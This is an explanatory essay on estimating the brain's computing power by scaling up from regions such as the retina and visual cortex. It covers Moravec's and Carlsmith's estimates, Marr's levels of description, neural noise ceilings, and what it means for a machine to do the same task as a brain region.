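# Defining when a machine performs the same task as a brain region

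## Estimating the brain's computing power from one region

The functional method is a way to estimate how much computing power would be enough to do everything the human brain does. An estimator picks a brain region whose job some machine already does, works out how many arithmetic operations per second the machine needs, and scales the result up to the whole brain. The usual starting points are the retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles signals from the eyes. Their rough machine counterparts are robot vision programs, which find edges and motion in video, and artificial neural networks, which name the objects in photographs.

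### FLOP/s and the forecasting of AI

Most estimates of the brain's computing power use FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. The estimates span many powers of ten, so this section uses a shorthand in which 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.

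AI forecasters wanted to estimate the brain's computing power because they hoped to use it to predict when AI would match the brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. If so, the important date is when computing power equal to the brain's becomes cheap. Scaling up from the retina, he estimated the brain's power at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or about 1e14 computer instructions per second, and predicted that cheap machines would reach that level in the 2020s. He checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower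 to chess. This check is weak because no independent evidence establishes what fraction Kasparov could apply.

Moravec recognized the objection that hardware does nothing without the right software. In machine learning, developers have to train that software, which takes far more computation than running it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP per image and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. The computation needed to run a system still affects the computation needed to train it, because training means running the system a great many times. The brain figure therefore also became an input to estimates of when developers could afford to train various kinds of AI.

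Carlsmith had this use in mind. He wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know when AI systems might do what people can do, because the answer affects its grants on risks from advanced AI. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was also drawing on his analysis in a study of training costs. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, including the functional method. He put more weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling cell by cell and gave him 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Overall, he thought that 1e15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and that a requirement above 1e21 was unlikely (under 10%). The V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 at the time, performs up to about 1e14 FLOP/s.

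The estimate is of how many FLOP/s would be enough, and Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary of the same work, explains what this means with a bridge analogy. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge, and knows of only one existing bridge, made of steel, can try to work out how many bricks would do what that much steel does. The resulting number of bricks suffices but need not be the smallest that would, and calling it the number "equivalent" to the steel bridge has no clear meaning. FLOP/s also leave out memory and the speed at which data moves around a machine, and Carlsmith assumes that both are adequate.

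### The formula and its assumptions

As a formula, the functional method is:

brain estimate = machine's FLOP/s × S / f

The scaling factor, S, is how many times larger the whole brain is than the region. The coverage fraction, f, is the share of the region's function that the machine's task captures. If the machine did everything the region does, f would be 1. Many estimates leave out f, which amounts to setting it to 1.

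Suppose a region has 1% of the brain's neurons, and a machine needs 1e10 FLOP/s to perform the region's task. S is then 100. If that task is all the region does, f is 1 and the brain estimate is 1e12 FLOP/s. If the region also does nine other tasks of equal size that the machine doesn't perform, f is 0.1 and the estimate is 1e13 FLOP/s. If the machine's task is only a thousandth of what the region does, f is 0.001 and the estimate is 1e15 FLOP/s. The three estimates differ only because f differs.

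Dividing by f is correct only if the part of the function that the machine misses takes as much computation per unit of function as the part it captures. Suppose that in the case where f is 0.1, the missing nine tenths take ten times as much computation per unit. The region then needs 1e10 FLOP/s for the captured tenth and 9e11 FLOP/s for the rest, which makes the brain estimate about 9e13 FLOP/s instead of the formula's 1e13. The formula can also overestimate, because functions can share computation. A network that finds edges in order to name objects has already done some of the computation needed to locate them, so adding the second function might take little more.

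A more awkward difficulty is that nobody has a unit of function for measuring f. Carlsmith needs a number of this kind for his estimate from the visual cortex, where it is the share of the region's capacity that goes to tasks like image classification. He tries values from 0.3% to 10% and calls his estimates "very made-up".

S is also uncertain, because it varies with whether one compares brain and region by mass, volume, energy use, or the number of neurons or synapses (the junctions between neurons). For the retina, Carlsmith gets a factor of 1e3 to 1e4 by neurons and 1e5 to 1e6 by synapses. He also reports that Moravec preferred mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, while Anders Sandberg objected that the tissues differ in structure and preferred to count neurons.

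Whatever measure S is based on, multiplying by it assumes that the rest of the brain needs as many FLOP/s per neuron or per gram as the region does. The retina differs from the rest of the brain in several ways. It probably changes less with experience, its cells have fewer connections, and less of its signalling feeds back. These differences do not show that the rest of the brain needs more FLOP/s per neuron. Carlsmith notes that Moravec argued for the reverse, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have given the retina more computation than average neural tissue.

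The first term in the formula, the machine's FLOP/s, also needs care because it measures the computation used by one particular program. An inefficient program will produce a high figure for reasons unrelated to the brain.

### From the eye to the visual cortex

Light entering a human eye falls on about 100 million photoreceptors in the retina. In the retina's middle layer, bipolar cells carry the photoreceptors' signals onward to the retinal ganglion cells, while horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways. Each eye has only about a million ganglion cells, so the retina condenses the signals a good deal along the way. Each ganglion cell responds mainly to light in one small patch of the image (its receptive field), and its fibre runs through the optic nerve to the brain.

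The retina is attractive to estimators because, unlike the cortex, it has a clear boundary. Its output leaves through the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, so a machine that put the right signal on every fibre would do for the brain what the retina does.

Most signals from the optic nerve go to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, and from there to V1, the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. Neurons in V1 respond to simple features such as lines and edges at a particular angle. Beyond V1, neuroscientists distinguish two pathways. The ventral pathway, which is used for recognising objects, runs forward along the lower side of the brain. It passes through V4, whose neurons are traditionally thought to respond to curves and colours, and ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to complex shapes such as faces. The dorsal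 pathway runs upward to the parietal lobe and handles motion, location, and the guidance of movements such as reaching. This split is a simplification, since the two pathways exchange signals, but it suggests that an image-classifying network might correspond to some part of the ventral pathway. It might correspond only to the part that handles core object recognition, which means naming an object seen briefly in central vision despite changes in position, size and background.

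Carlsmith estimates that V1 contains roughly 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons, and the whole visual cortex 1% to 10%. The top of each range is ten times the bottom, so S is also uncertain by a factor of ten.

### Recording a neuron, and the limit on predicting it

Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel down the cell's fibre. To record them, an experimenter places a fine electrode beside the cell, shows the animal an image, and counts the spikes in a short window after it appears. Most such recordings from V1, V4 and IT come from monkeys. In people, researchers more often use fMRI, a scanning technique that tracks changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons.

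Either way, the experimenter has a list of responses, one per image. A researcher can then fit a model to the responses for some images and test how well it predicts the rest. The model's score on this test is its neural predictivity. Task accuracy, by contrast, is how often a system gives the right answer on a benchmark, regardless of what happens inside it.

No model can predict the responses perfectly, because a neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same image appears. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, treat a response as the sum of a signal, which is reproducible, and noise, which shrinks when one averages over repeats. The variance of the signal is the explainable variance, the part that a model of the input could in principle predict. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach. For responses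 averaged over n repeats, and with the score expressed as a correlation, it is:

noise ceiling = √( signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / n) )

Suppose a neuron's spike count has a signal variance of 9 across images and a noise variance of 16 across repeats. With one presentation of each image, the signal makes up 9/25, or 36%, of the total variance, and the ceiling is √0.36 = 0.6. Averaging over 16 repeats cuts the noise variance to 1, which raises the signal's share to 90% and the ceiling to about 0.95.

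Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.48 with the single presentations. That is 80% of the highest possible correlation, 0.6. Squaring both correlations shows that the model explains 0.23 of the variance out of a possible 0.36, or 64% of the explainable variance. Against the 16-repeat averages, the same model would correlate at about 0.76 and still explain 64% of the explainable variance. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many repeats went into the data and whether the correlation has been squared. The ceiling is also defined in different ways. Maier and colleagues express it as a correlation, while *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) defines it as a share of variance. Confusing the two can inflate a model's score, and is common according to earlier work that Maier and colleagues cite.

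Researchers never observe the signal on its own, so they estimate the ceiling from how much responses vary between repeats. Maier and colleagues found that the standard methods underestimate it in some settings, for instance when the repeats come from different people. They tested this on fMRI and scalp EEG data, but not on recordings from single neurons. The estimate could also be too low within one person if their response to an image changes once it becomes familiar. Too low a ceiling makes a model look better than it is. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023), a study of brain responses to stories, notes that random noise can also push a voxel's score above its ceiling.

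"Noise" here means any activity that does not recur when the same image is shown again, and some of it may serve a purpose unrelated to the image. A model could therefore explain all of the explainable variance in a region and still miss part of what the region does.

### The spread of the retina estimates

Carlsmith's retina-based figures for the whole brain run from 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s, a factor of a hundred million. The choice of S accounts for a factor of a thousand at most. Much of the rest depends on what counts as the retina's job. The low figures rest on Moravec's assumption that the retina detects edges and motion, while the high ones come from neural networks trained to reproduce the recorded spikes of ganglion cells. Part of the gap may also be wasted computation, since Carlsmith finds it plausible that these networks use more FLOP/s, possibly many more, than the retina's work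 requires. Estimating that waste requires a match criterion, which specifies what a machine must get right to count as doing a region's job.

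## What it means for a machine and a brain region to do the same task

A match criterion has to start from a description of what the region does, and any piece of brain tissue has several true descriptions. A description can name the problem the tissue solves, the procedure it follows, or the cells and chemicals that carry out the procedure. A machine may fit one of these descriptions and none of the others. The standard terms for these kinds of description come from David Marr, a neuroscientist who moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s because he thought the best way to find out what is difficult about seeing was to try to program it.

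### Marr's three levels

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision* (1982), Marr introduces the levels with a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he calls computational, is what the device does and why. The register adds, turning pairs of numbers into single numbers, such as 3 and 4 into 7. It adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and putting a free item in the basket shouldn't change the total, whereas multiplying by a price of zero would make the whole basket free. The order in which the goods are rung up shouldn't matter either. These expectations point to addition, however the register represents numbers and whatever it is made of.

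The middle level is how the device does the task, which includes the form in which it holds the numbers (the representation) and the steps it performs on them (the algorithm). Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals, powers of two are easy to spot in binary, and multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. With Arabic numerals, a natural algorithm for addition is to add the rightmost digits, carry if necessary, and move left. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil and a register full of transistors can follow the same algorithm on completely different hardware.

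The levels are only loosely tied to one another. Marr (1976) calls them "nearly independent" in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, an earlier working paper that has four levels instead of three. In his account, the problem determines what to compute, the hardware determines which mechanisms are available, and the choice of algorithm depends on both. An algorithm that suits neurons, which are slow but work in parallel by the billion, might therefore be a poor choice for a graphics processor, so a programmer who wants a machine to solve the brain's problem has good reason to use a different algorithm.

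### An edge filter at each level

Many retinal ganglion cells signal the difference between the light at the centre of their receptive field and the light in a ring around it. This difference is zero where brightness is uniform and nonzero near an edge. Image-processing programs get much the same result by blurring one copy of an image slightly and another heavily, then subtracting one copy from the other.

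To match the retina at the computational level, a program has to produce the right difference at each position. It can use any method, but the method affects how much computation it needs. Suppose the filter covers 15 by 15 pixels. Applying it directly takes 225 multiplications and 224 additions per position, or 449 FLOP. If the two blurs are bell-shaped, each can instead run as a pass along the rows followed by a pass along the columns, which reduces the total to 117 FLOP. The outputs are the same apart from rounding. For a million positions, ten times a second, the direct method needs about 4.5e9 FLOP/s (4.5 billion) and the row-and-column method about 1.2e9.

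Even at this level, "detects edges" is ambiguous, because it can mean finding changes in brightness or finding where objects end. Marr recalls that early researchers in machine vision expected edges to be easy to find and discovered that they were not. The edges that matter most for the three-dimensional layout of a scene often produce no visible change in brightness, while any textured surface produces many changes that are not the edges of anything. The filter finds only changes in brightness, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a machine finds where objects end because it runs the filter.

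To match the retina at the middle level, the program would have to go through the same steps. It would need an intermediate quantity for the light pooled from the surround, as the retina has in its horizontal cells, and would have to subtract it at a corresponding stage. It would also need a similar representation. The retina uses different cells for spots brighter and darker than their surroundings because a cell cannot fire fewer than zero spikes, whereas a program could use one signed number. A program that did the blurring by a mathematical shortcut with no counterpart in the retina would not match it at this level, even with a perfect output.

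At the hardware level, the machine would have to reproduce voltages across cell membranes, the release of chemical transmitters, and perhaps the opening and closing of single channels in the membrane. Carlsmith reports that Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating a whole brain would take anywhere from 1e15 FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 1e43, for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. He considers these figures very rough, but the spread of 28 powers of ten comes entirely from the choice of how much detail to copy.

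### What a claim of a match has to specify

Carlsmith defines a task as a specified relationship between a set of inputs and a set of outputs. One of his examples is to read newly written problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, and within six hours give answers that would earn a perfect score. He specifies the inputs, the outputs, the tolerated error (none) and the time allowed, but leaves open how the answers are produced. Anyone who claims that a machine performs the same task as a brain region has to make the same five choices, including whether the method matters.

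The range of inputs matters because a machine with a big enough memory could store the right answer for every input on a fixed list and do almost no arithmetic. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, rule this out by requiring that a model run successfully on new examples of the kind of input the real system receives. That leaves the question of how different the new examples are allowed to be, since a program that handles clear photographs of single objects may fail on cluttered scenes or in fog.

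The outputs must have a definite location and form. An output could be a label such as "dog" or a count of spikes from each of a thousand neurons.

A machine's errors can be compared with a person's by how many there are or by which ones they are. Suppose that a person and a program each label 90 out of 100 images correctly but never make the same mistake. Their accuracy is equal, yet both are right on only 80 images. The program counts as doing the same task if the criterion is average accuracy, but not if it is the pattern of errors. Cao and Yamins use this contrast to argue more generally that a model can be good enough for a capacity under a coarse description but inadequate under a finer one. They add that networks with high accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to make errors that are fairly, but not completely, consistent with people's. Carlsmith does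 not require a machine to repeat any human mistakes.

The time allowed affects the estimate because FLOP/s is the FLOP used divided by that time. A network that uses 1e9 FLOP per image needs 1e10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second, the rate at which people can recognise images, and 1e9 FLOP/s to process one image a second.

The remaining choice is whether the machine's internal steps must match the brain region's. Carlsmith does not require this, but some neuroscientists would. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, for example, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) would require a model to match recorded neural activity as well as behaviour.

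Two common claims about machines and the ventral pathway settle these points differently:

| | "Recognises objects as well as people do" | "Reproduces the firing of IT neurons" |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New photographs of objects from an agreed list of categories | New images of the kind that the experimenter showed the animal |
| Outputs | One label per image | One spike count per neuron per image |
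| Tolerated error | As many wrong labels as people give | A prediction score close to the noise ceiling |
| Time | The viewing and answering time that people get | The window in which the experimenter counted spikes |
| Internal steps | Do not count | Do not count before IT, unless the test covers V1 and V4 too |

Labeling objects correctly and matching neural activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex do not imply each other. A classifier could give the right labels even if no part of it resembled IT. A model could also predict every spike count in IT without naming a single object, because naming objects would require a further step that converts the counts into names.

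### The output of a region

When a person says "dog", anyone can mark the answer right or wrong. IT instead sends spikes to other regions, and the spikes alone don't establish whether they represent the category "dog" or, for instance, the animal's position and the direction it is facing. Cao and Yamins note that experimenters can extract position, size and pose from IT about as directly as the object's category. "IT recognises objects" is therefore an interpretation of what IT does, and a machine that recognises objects has matched that interpretation.

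Such interpretations can be wrong, as Marr's was for the retina. In 1971 Edwin Land and John McCann proposed that the visual system separates the colour of a surface from the lighting on it by discarding gradual changes in brightness, which mostly come from the lighting, and keeping sharp ones. The computer scientist Berthold Horn devised an algorithm for this, and Marr suggested how neurons in the retina might carry it out. By the time he wrote *Vision*, he no longer believed this was a correct analysis of either colour vision or the retina. Someone estimating the computation needed to do the retina's task would have assessed a program for separating surface colour from lighting under his earlier theory, and a different program under a later one, even though the cells were the same.

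Recording from more cells is not enough alone to determine whether a machine and a brain region do the same task. In 1972 Charles Gross and colleagues described neurons in monkey IT that seemed to detect hands. Marr complained that nobody could learn from this finding how to program a hand detector or why one would be useful to a brain.

A region's activity can also carry information that the rest of the brain ignores. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle distinguish information that a region merely encodes from information that the brain reads out and uses. For example, experimenters can tell from the activity of face-selective neurons whether someone is looking at a house or a chair. If the brain doesn't use that activity to recognise houses and chairs, recognising them is not part of the region's job, however well a program can do it from the same activity.

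Prince and colleagues illustrate the problem with fMRI data from the fusiform face area, a part of the human visual cortex that responds strongly to faces. They used two statistical fits to predict one person's average response in this area from a single layer of AlexNet, an early image-classifying network. One fit could give positive or negative weight to any unit in the layer. The other favoured a small number of units, all with positive weights. The two fits predicted the responses to 1,000 new images about equally well. The researchers then switched off the 1% of units with the largest weights in each fit and checked which of 1,000 categories AlexNet became worse at recognising. The two patterns of impairment had a correlation of only 0.149. With the positive-only fit, several of the most impaired categories were ones whose photographs contain faces, such as trombones and balance beams.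 With the other fit, the most impaired categories included container ships and poles.

Two models can predict the same response from a brain region but match the region to different computations in the network. The lesions were in AlexNet, not in a person, so the experiment can't show which fit is closer to the brain, but it does show that a good prediction score doesn't settle that question.

A machine does a brain region's job, whatever that job is, if engineers could remove the region, connect the machine in its place, and have the rest of the brain carry on as before. This criterion doesn't require interpreting what the region does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, mention such replacement as one possible test of whether scientists understand a region, and note that some engineers are pursuing it for sensory and memory systems. How much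 error the test allows depends on the regions that receive the output. The machine can get the timing of each spike wrong if those regions respond only to the average firing rate over a tenth of a second, but not if they use precise timing. Spike counts from IT are internal to the monkey, but they are IT's output, so comparing them with a model's predictions tests IT's behaviour, not its internal workings.

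### The microprocessor experiment

Without a replacement part for a brain region, neuroscientists infer what the region does from its wiring, its activity and the effects of damage. Jonas and Kording tested how well such inferences work on a device that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 microprocessor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring, and built a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. The simulator tracks the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire.

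Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal. They then applied methods neuroscientists use on brains to the chip that ran the games. They analysed its wiring diagram, removed transistors one at a time, measured what each transistor responded to, looked for correlations between transistors, averaged the activity of local areas, estimated which parts influenced which, and analysed recordings of the whole chip.

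Removing a single transistor had no effect on any game in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Another 385 transistors mattered for some games but not others. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add two binary digits, and some games depend on particular circuits more than other games do. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors. The analysis of the wiring was also misleading. It sorted the transistors into several types, though the chip physically has only one. Some of these types did have a real role; one group, for example, held the transistors that store information between steps. Overall, the methods found structure in the data but did not recover the organisation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to a unit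 that does arithmetic.

The functional method could greatly overestimate such a chip's computing power. Suppose an estimator finds 50 *Donkey Kong* transistors and assumes that they alone play the game. The scaling factor is 3,510 divided by 50, or about 70, so the estimator concludes that the chip has 70 times the computing power needed to play *Donkey Kong*. But the 50 transistors could not have played the game without the others.

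How far this applies to brains is open to dispute. Marr had remarked decades earlier that recording from single elements of a computer would be unlikely to reveal what they were doing, but that the same approach had seemed to work better in brains. A general-purpose processor reuses the same circuits for every program, whereas parts of the visual cortex look more specialised. Prince and colleagues cite evidence from patients and experiments that links the stimuli a visual region responds to most with the abilities that suffer when the region is disrupted. Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips differ, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip is small and has no randomness, and the experimenter can observe and change everything in it. They also accept that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made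 the chip repeat a single operation, but add that neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation in a brain either. The experiment is good evidence that these methods can assign the wrong job to a part, but it doesn't show how often they do so in the visual cortex.

### Whether the inside has to match

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), distinguished two ways in which a program can be equivalent to a mind. A program is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Pylyshyn sought strong equivalence because he wanted to explain how people think. Timing can help distinguish the two. People who add in columns take longer when there are more digits to carry, so a strongly equivalent program should need more steps for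 those sums, while a pocket calculator is at best weakly equivalent to these people.

Cao and Yamins also want explanations, and they set a demanding standard. They start from a requirement by the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver that a model's variables correspond to parts and activities of the real mechanism, and that the relations between the variables correspond to causes and effects in it. They add that the model must run, and that researchers should compare it with a brain the way they already compare brains with each other. The neurons of two monkeys don't match one to one, so predicting one monkey's neural activity from another's requires a systematic mapping between them. The similarity researchers find between two animals of the same species is then the baseline for judging a model.

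They think the right level of description is the least detailed one that still includes whatever matters for the capacity in question and predicts the system's behaviour. An artificial network need not respond to drugs as a brain does, for example, but a diagram with one box for each visual area leaves out too much to categorise an image from its pixels. For vision, they provisionally settle on networks in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple rule to the total, such as setting negative values to zero. Running such a network takes about two FLOP per connection each time a unit updates, one to multiply and one to add. A unit with 1,000 inputs that updates ten times a second therefore needs about 20,000 FLOP/s, and a more detailed model of the same neuron would need more.

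Weak equivalence seems to be enough for estimating computing power. The aim is to find how much computation would suffice for the task, so the machine doesn't need to perform it the way the brain does. For example, a program that poorly explains how the retina works can still show how many FLOP/s are enough to do what the retina does.

That argument covers the region, but the functional method then multiplies by the scaling factor, and weak equivalence can fail badly at this step. Carlsmith points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which can have up to ten digits each, takes a person a great many spikes and a computer one FLOP. Suppose the multiplication takes someone 100 seconds and occupies a tenth of the brain. A machine needs 0.01 FLOP/s to keep up, and multiplying by ten gives 0.1 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This estimate is absurd, even though the machine matches the person perfectly.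 The coverage fraction in the formula is tiny because multiplication uses very little of what those neurons can do. Carlsmith replies that the brain did not evolve to multiply large numbers, and that spotting predators and food is a better test of its computing potential. This is a reason to prefer vision to arithmetic, but it does not show how much better vision is.

Internal similarity would help justify scaling up an estimate from one region to the rest of the brain. If a machine has a unit for each neuron and does the task in roughly the same way as the region, its FLOP/s per neuron partly reflect what neurons do, which gives some reason to expect a similar figure elsewhere in the brain. If the machine produces the same output by an unrelated method, the figure may apply only to that task. An estimator can still use such a machine to estimate the region's FLOP/s, but has a weaker case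 for scaling up the result.

Another objection is that the levels are not distinct enough to say which algorithm a brain region uses. Patricia Churchland, a philosopher, and Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, argued in *The Computational Brain* (1992) that the nervous system is organised on many scales, from molecules through synapses, neurons and networks to whole systems. A single neuron is part of a network's hardware, but it also has its own function. They also doubted that anyone could find the brain's algorithms without studying its hardware. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the MOS 6502. If someone asks how many FLOP/s it takes to play *Donkey Kong* the way that chip does, it is unclear whether a program must imitate each transistor, each logic gate or only the overall design.

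This objection is most serious for strong equivalence, which needs a fact about which steps belong to the algorithm. A claim about inputs and outputs does not need that fact, but it still requires a choice about how much detail to include, such as whether to treat a region's output as firing rates or as exactly timed spikes.

### Cheapest, brain-like and findable programs

In an appendix, Carlsmith finds that "the brain's FLOP/s" could mean several things, with different numerical answers. He tests a concept partly by applying it to an ordinary processor. A concept meant to capture computing capacity should give 1e14 FLOP/s for the V100 graphics processor.

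The computing power needed to match the brain could mean the least that any program would need to perform the brain's tasks, however the program works. This is the simplest definition, but the minimum is very hard to find because an existing system shows only how much is enough. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks with close to maximum efficiency and uses most of its resources on them. If he is right, the brain's own workings would be better evidence of the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

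Another meaning is the number of FLOP/s needed to run a program that works like the brain, but it is hard to say how similar the program has to be. A program might divide its work between two halves as the brain does between its hemispheres, but do everything within each half in a way that no brain would. If that counts as brain-like, we still have to find the program that needs the fewest FLOP/s for each half. If it doesn't, the definition has to require similarity at a lower level. Carlsmith considers using the lowest level that is still part of the algorithm, but for a V100 chip this might mean simulating transistors, which would take far more than the 1e14 FLOP/s the chip performs. Using the highest level could give an estimate that is too low, because an efficient program with the same overall design might need fewer FLOP/s than the chip performs. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, suggested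 that every state of the program should correspond to a state of the brain, and every change of state to a change in the brain. Carlsmith thinks that something like this might work, though the result would depend on how accurate the correspondence has to be and on which operations count as basic.

His detailed probabilities are for one type of brain-like program, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary. The program has a unit for each neuron and a connection for each synapse, and these play roughly the same roles as the originals. His median estimate of the compute it needs is about 1e15 FLOP/s. He gives about a 15% chance that it needs less than 1e13 FLOP/s and about a 5% chance that it needs more than 1e21.

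He also looks at comparisons with ordinary computers. Counting the brain's operations per second is not very useful, because the count depends on whether an operation means a spike crossing a synapse or a channel opening in a membrane. He finds it more promising to ask how many FLOP/s are needed for the most demanding useful task that a perfectly skilled programmer could get the device to do. For a V100, this gives the correct figure of 1e14. For a brain, one would first have to decide what counts as programming it, which presumably includes teaching someone by talking to them but not rebuilding their neurons into a different device.

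The last meaning is the computing power needed by a program that people could find, through research or by training a network. Carlsmith's favourite version is the computing power needed by the first human-built systems that perform the tasks, because it bears most directly on when such systems might arrive. He considers the functional method especially relevant here, since it starts from machines that people have already built. The computing power that an existing image classifier uses reflects what researchers have found so far, and it is an upper limit on the minimum needed for the same task, with the same inputs and the same tolerated error. A program that works as the visual cortex does could need more or less.

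## What the retina computes besides edges and motion

Before estimating how much computation the retina's job takes, Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, had to decide what the job is. He took each of the million ganglion cells to signal a difference in brightness in its own patch of the image, either across space (an edge) or over time (motion), about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, which gives:

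1e6 ganglion cells × 100 instructions × 10 detections per second = 1e9 instructions per second

This allows 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell, or about 10 for each of the retina's roughly 100 million neurons. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, because some instructions only move data, but the difference is small compared with the factors discussed below.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes a billion operations a second as the computation needed for the retina's edge and motion detecting functions. He then scaled this figure up to the whole brain without correcting for anything else the retina does, so in effect his f is 1.

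### Centre-surround filtering

The retina's edge filter from the previous section is usually called centre-surround filtering. In a simple example, a ganglion cell's centre is one pixel and its surround is the eight neighbouring pixels. The cell's output is the brightness of the centre minus the average brightness of the surround. In even light of 80 units, the output is 80 − 80 = 0. If a vertical edge lies next to the centre pixel, with a brightness of 80 on the cell's side and 20 on the other, three of the eight surround pixels drop to 20. The surround average drops to 57.5, and the output is 22.5. A cell just across the edge has a centre of 20 and a surround average of 42.5, so its output is −22.5. One pixel further from the edge on either side, the output is zero.

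This takes nine operations: seven additions, a division and a subtraction. Real receptive fields are larger and have no sharp borders, so researchers usually describe them as the difference between two bell-shaped curves. *Learning parallel and hierarchical mechanisms for edge detection* gives the cell's sensitivity to light at distance x from its centre as:

sensitivity = k_c × exp(−x² / 2r_c²) − k_s × exp(−x² / 2r_s²)

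Here k_c and k_s are the strengths of the centre and the surround, and r_c and r_s are their widths, with r_c smaller than r_s. The earlier 15-by-15 filter has this shape and needed 117 FLOP per position by the row-and-column method, so Moravec's 100 instructions is a reasonable estimate of the computation needed to detect an edge.

His motion detection is simpler still. A program subtracts a patch's earlier brightness from its current brightness, and a nonzero result means something changed. The result does not distinguish leftward from rightward motion, or a moving object from a moving eye.

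### Circuits with a threshold before the sum

Gollisch and Meister (2010), in *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed*, argue that the retina must do more than filter, because a much simpler retina could do that. The horseshoe crab sharpens images and adjusts to the light level within its layer of photoreceptors, whereas a vertebrate retina has at least 50 types of neuron with very specific wiring. The anatomy alone can't show what the extra cells are for, but the review also describes experiments in which ganglion cells respond to something much more specific than a difference in brightness.

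Many of the circuits behind these responses share a design. Each bipolar cell covers a small part of a ganglion cell's receptive field and passes on its signal only if it is above a threshold. The ganglion cell then adds up these signals. Y cells, which are ganglion cells that respond to moving texture, show why the threshold has to come before the addition. Suppose a fine grating shifts across four bipolar cells, so that the brightness rises by 10 at two of them and falls by 10 at the other two. The four changes sum to zero, so a cell that only added them would miss the motion. If the negative values are set to zero first, the sum is 20, whichever way the grating moved. This is why the two-curve formula fails for Y cells. Applying the threshold takes about one extra operation per input.

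Experimenters have found Y cells in many species and similar cells in primates.

### Adapting to light and contrast

Over a day, the light level outdoors varies by about nine powers of ten, but a neuron's firing rate can vary by only about two. The retina compensates by reducing its sensitivity in proportion to the average light. With the centre-surround filter alone, the edge in the example would produce an output of 225 instead of 22.5 in light ten times as strong. Dividing each output by the average brightness of the two sides of the edge (500 in the brighter light and 50 in the dimmer) gives 0.45 both times. The signal then depends on the fraction of light the surfaces reflect and not on how strongly they are lit. Most of the adjustment happens in the photoreceptors and some in the bipolar cells, before any ganglion cell fires.

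In near darkness, the retina has to separate the signal of a single photon from the electrical noise in the photoreceptors. In mice, the signal from each rod (the type of photoreceptor used in dim light) must pass a threshold before a bipolar cell adds it to the signals from tens of other rods. The threshold discards between half and three quarters of the real single-photon signals, but it removes so much noise that detection improves overall.

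Carlsmith asked Markus Meister, who co-wrote the review, how much computation all this takes. According to Open Philanthropy's non-verbatim notes, *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister said that a model with three changing variables gets light adaptation about 80% correct. He expected most of the computation in a retina model to come from the forward flow of signals through the circuit.

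The compute needed for adaptation depends on how many copies of the model are run. Suppose updating the three variables takes 15 FLOP. One copy for each ganglion cell, updated ten times a second, needs 1.5e8 FLOP/s, or 15% of Moravec's figure. One copy for each of 100 million photoreceptors, updated every 10 milliseconds, needs 1.5e11 FLOP/s, or 150 times his figure. The lower number seems closer to what adaptation requires, because adaptation takes from seconds to many minutes and neighbouring photoreceptors often receive similar amounts of light. But a model that had to reproduce each photoreceptor's response would need more compute.

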